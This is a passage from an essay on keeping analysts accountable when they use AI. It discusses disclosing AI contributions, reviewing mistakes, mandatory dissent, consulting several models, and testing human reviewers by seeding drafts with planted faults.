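An analyst's signature could easily become another empty formality. Some proposals within the profession try to prevent this by requiring analysts to say what AI contributed and which prompts they used, training them to question its output, and reviewing how AI-derived judgements led to mistakes. Reviews after mistakes are the most promising because they start from an outcome. Marking AI contributions sentence by sentence can miss the influence of a model that suggested how to frame the question, which may have affected every sentence, including those the analyst wrote herself.

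The same proposals call for mandatory devil's advocacy and the use of several models, so that analysts don't all arrive at the same answer. Mandatory dissent can become as formulaic as mandatory alternatives. The models may also share errors, as the four Claude models did in Li and colleagues' forecasts. An agency should check how often the dissent or the second model changes a judgement, and whether the change improves it.

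An agency could check the reviewers who sign off on drafts by planting faults. Suppose one in every 50 drafts that reach reviewers contains a planted fault, such as a citation that doesn't support its claim or a caveat copied from another file. A reviewer who handles 200 drafts a month would see four of these, too few to judge her by, but 25 reviewers would see 100, enough to tell whether the office catches most of them or hardly any. The faults have to vary, because reviewers may otherwise learn to spot only the planted kind. The agency would also need a dependable way to withdraw every planted draft that got through, since a false caveat that reached a minister would do the harm the exercise was meant to prevent.
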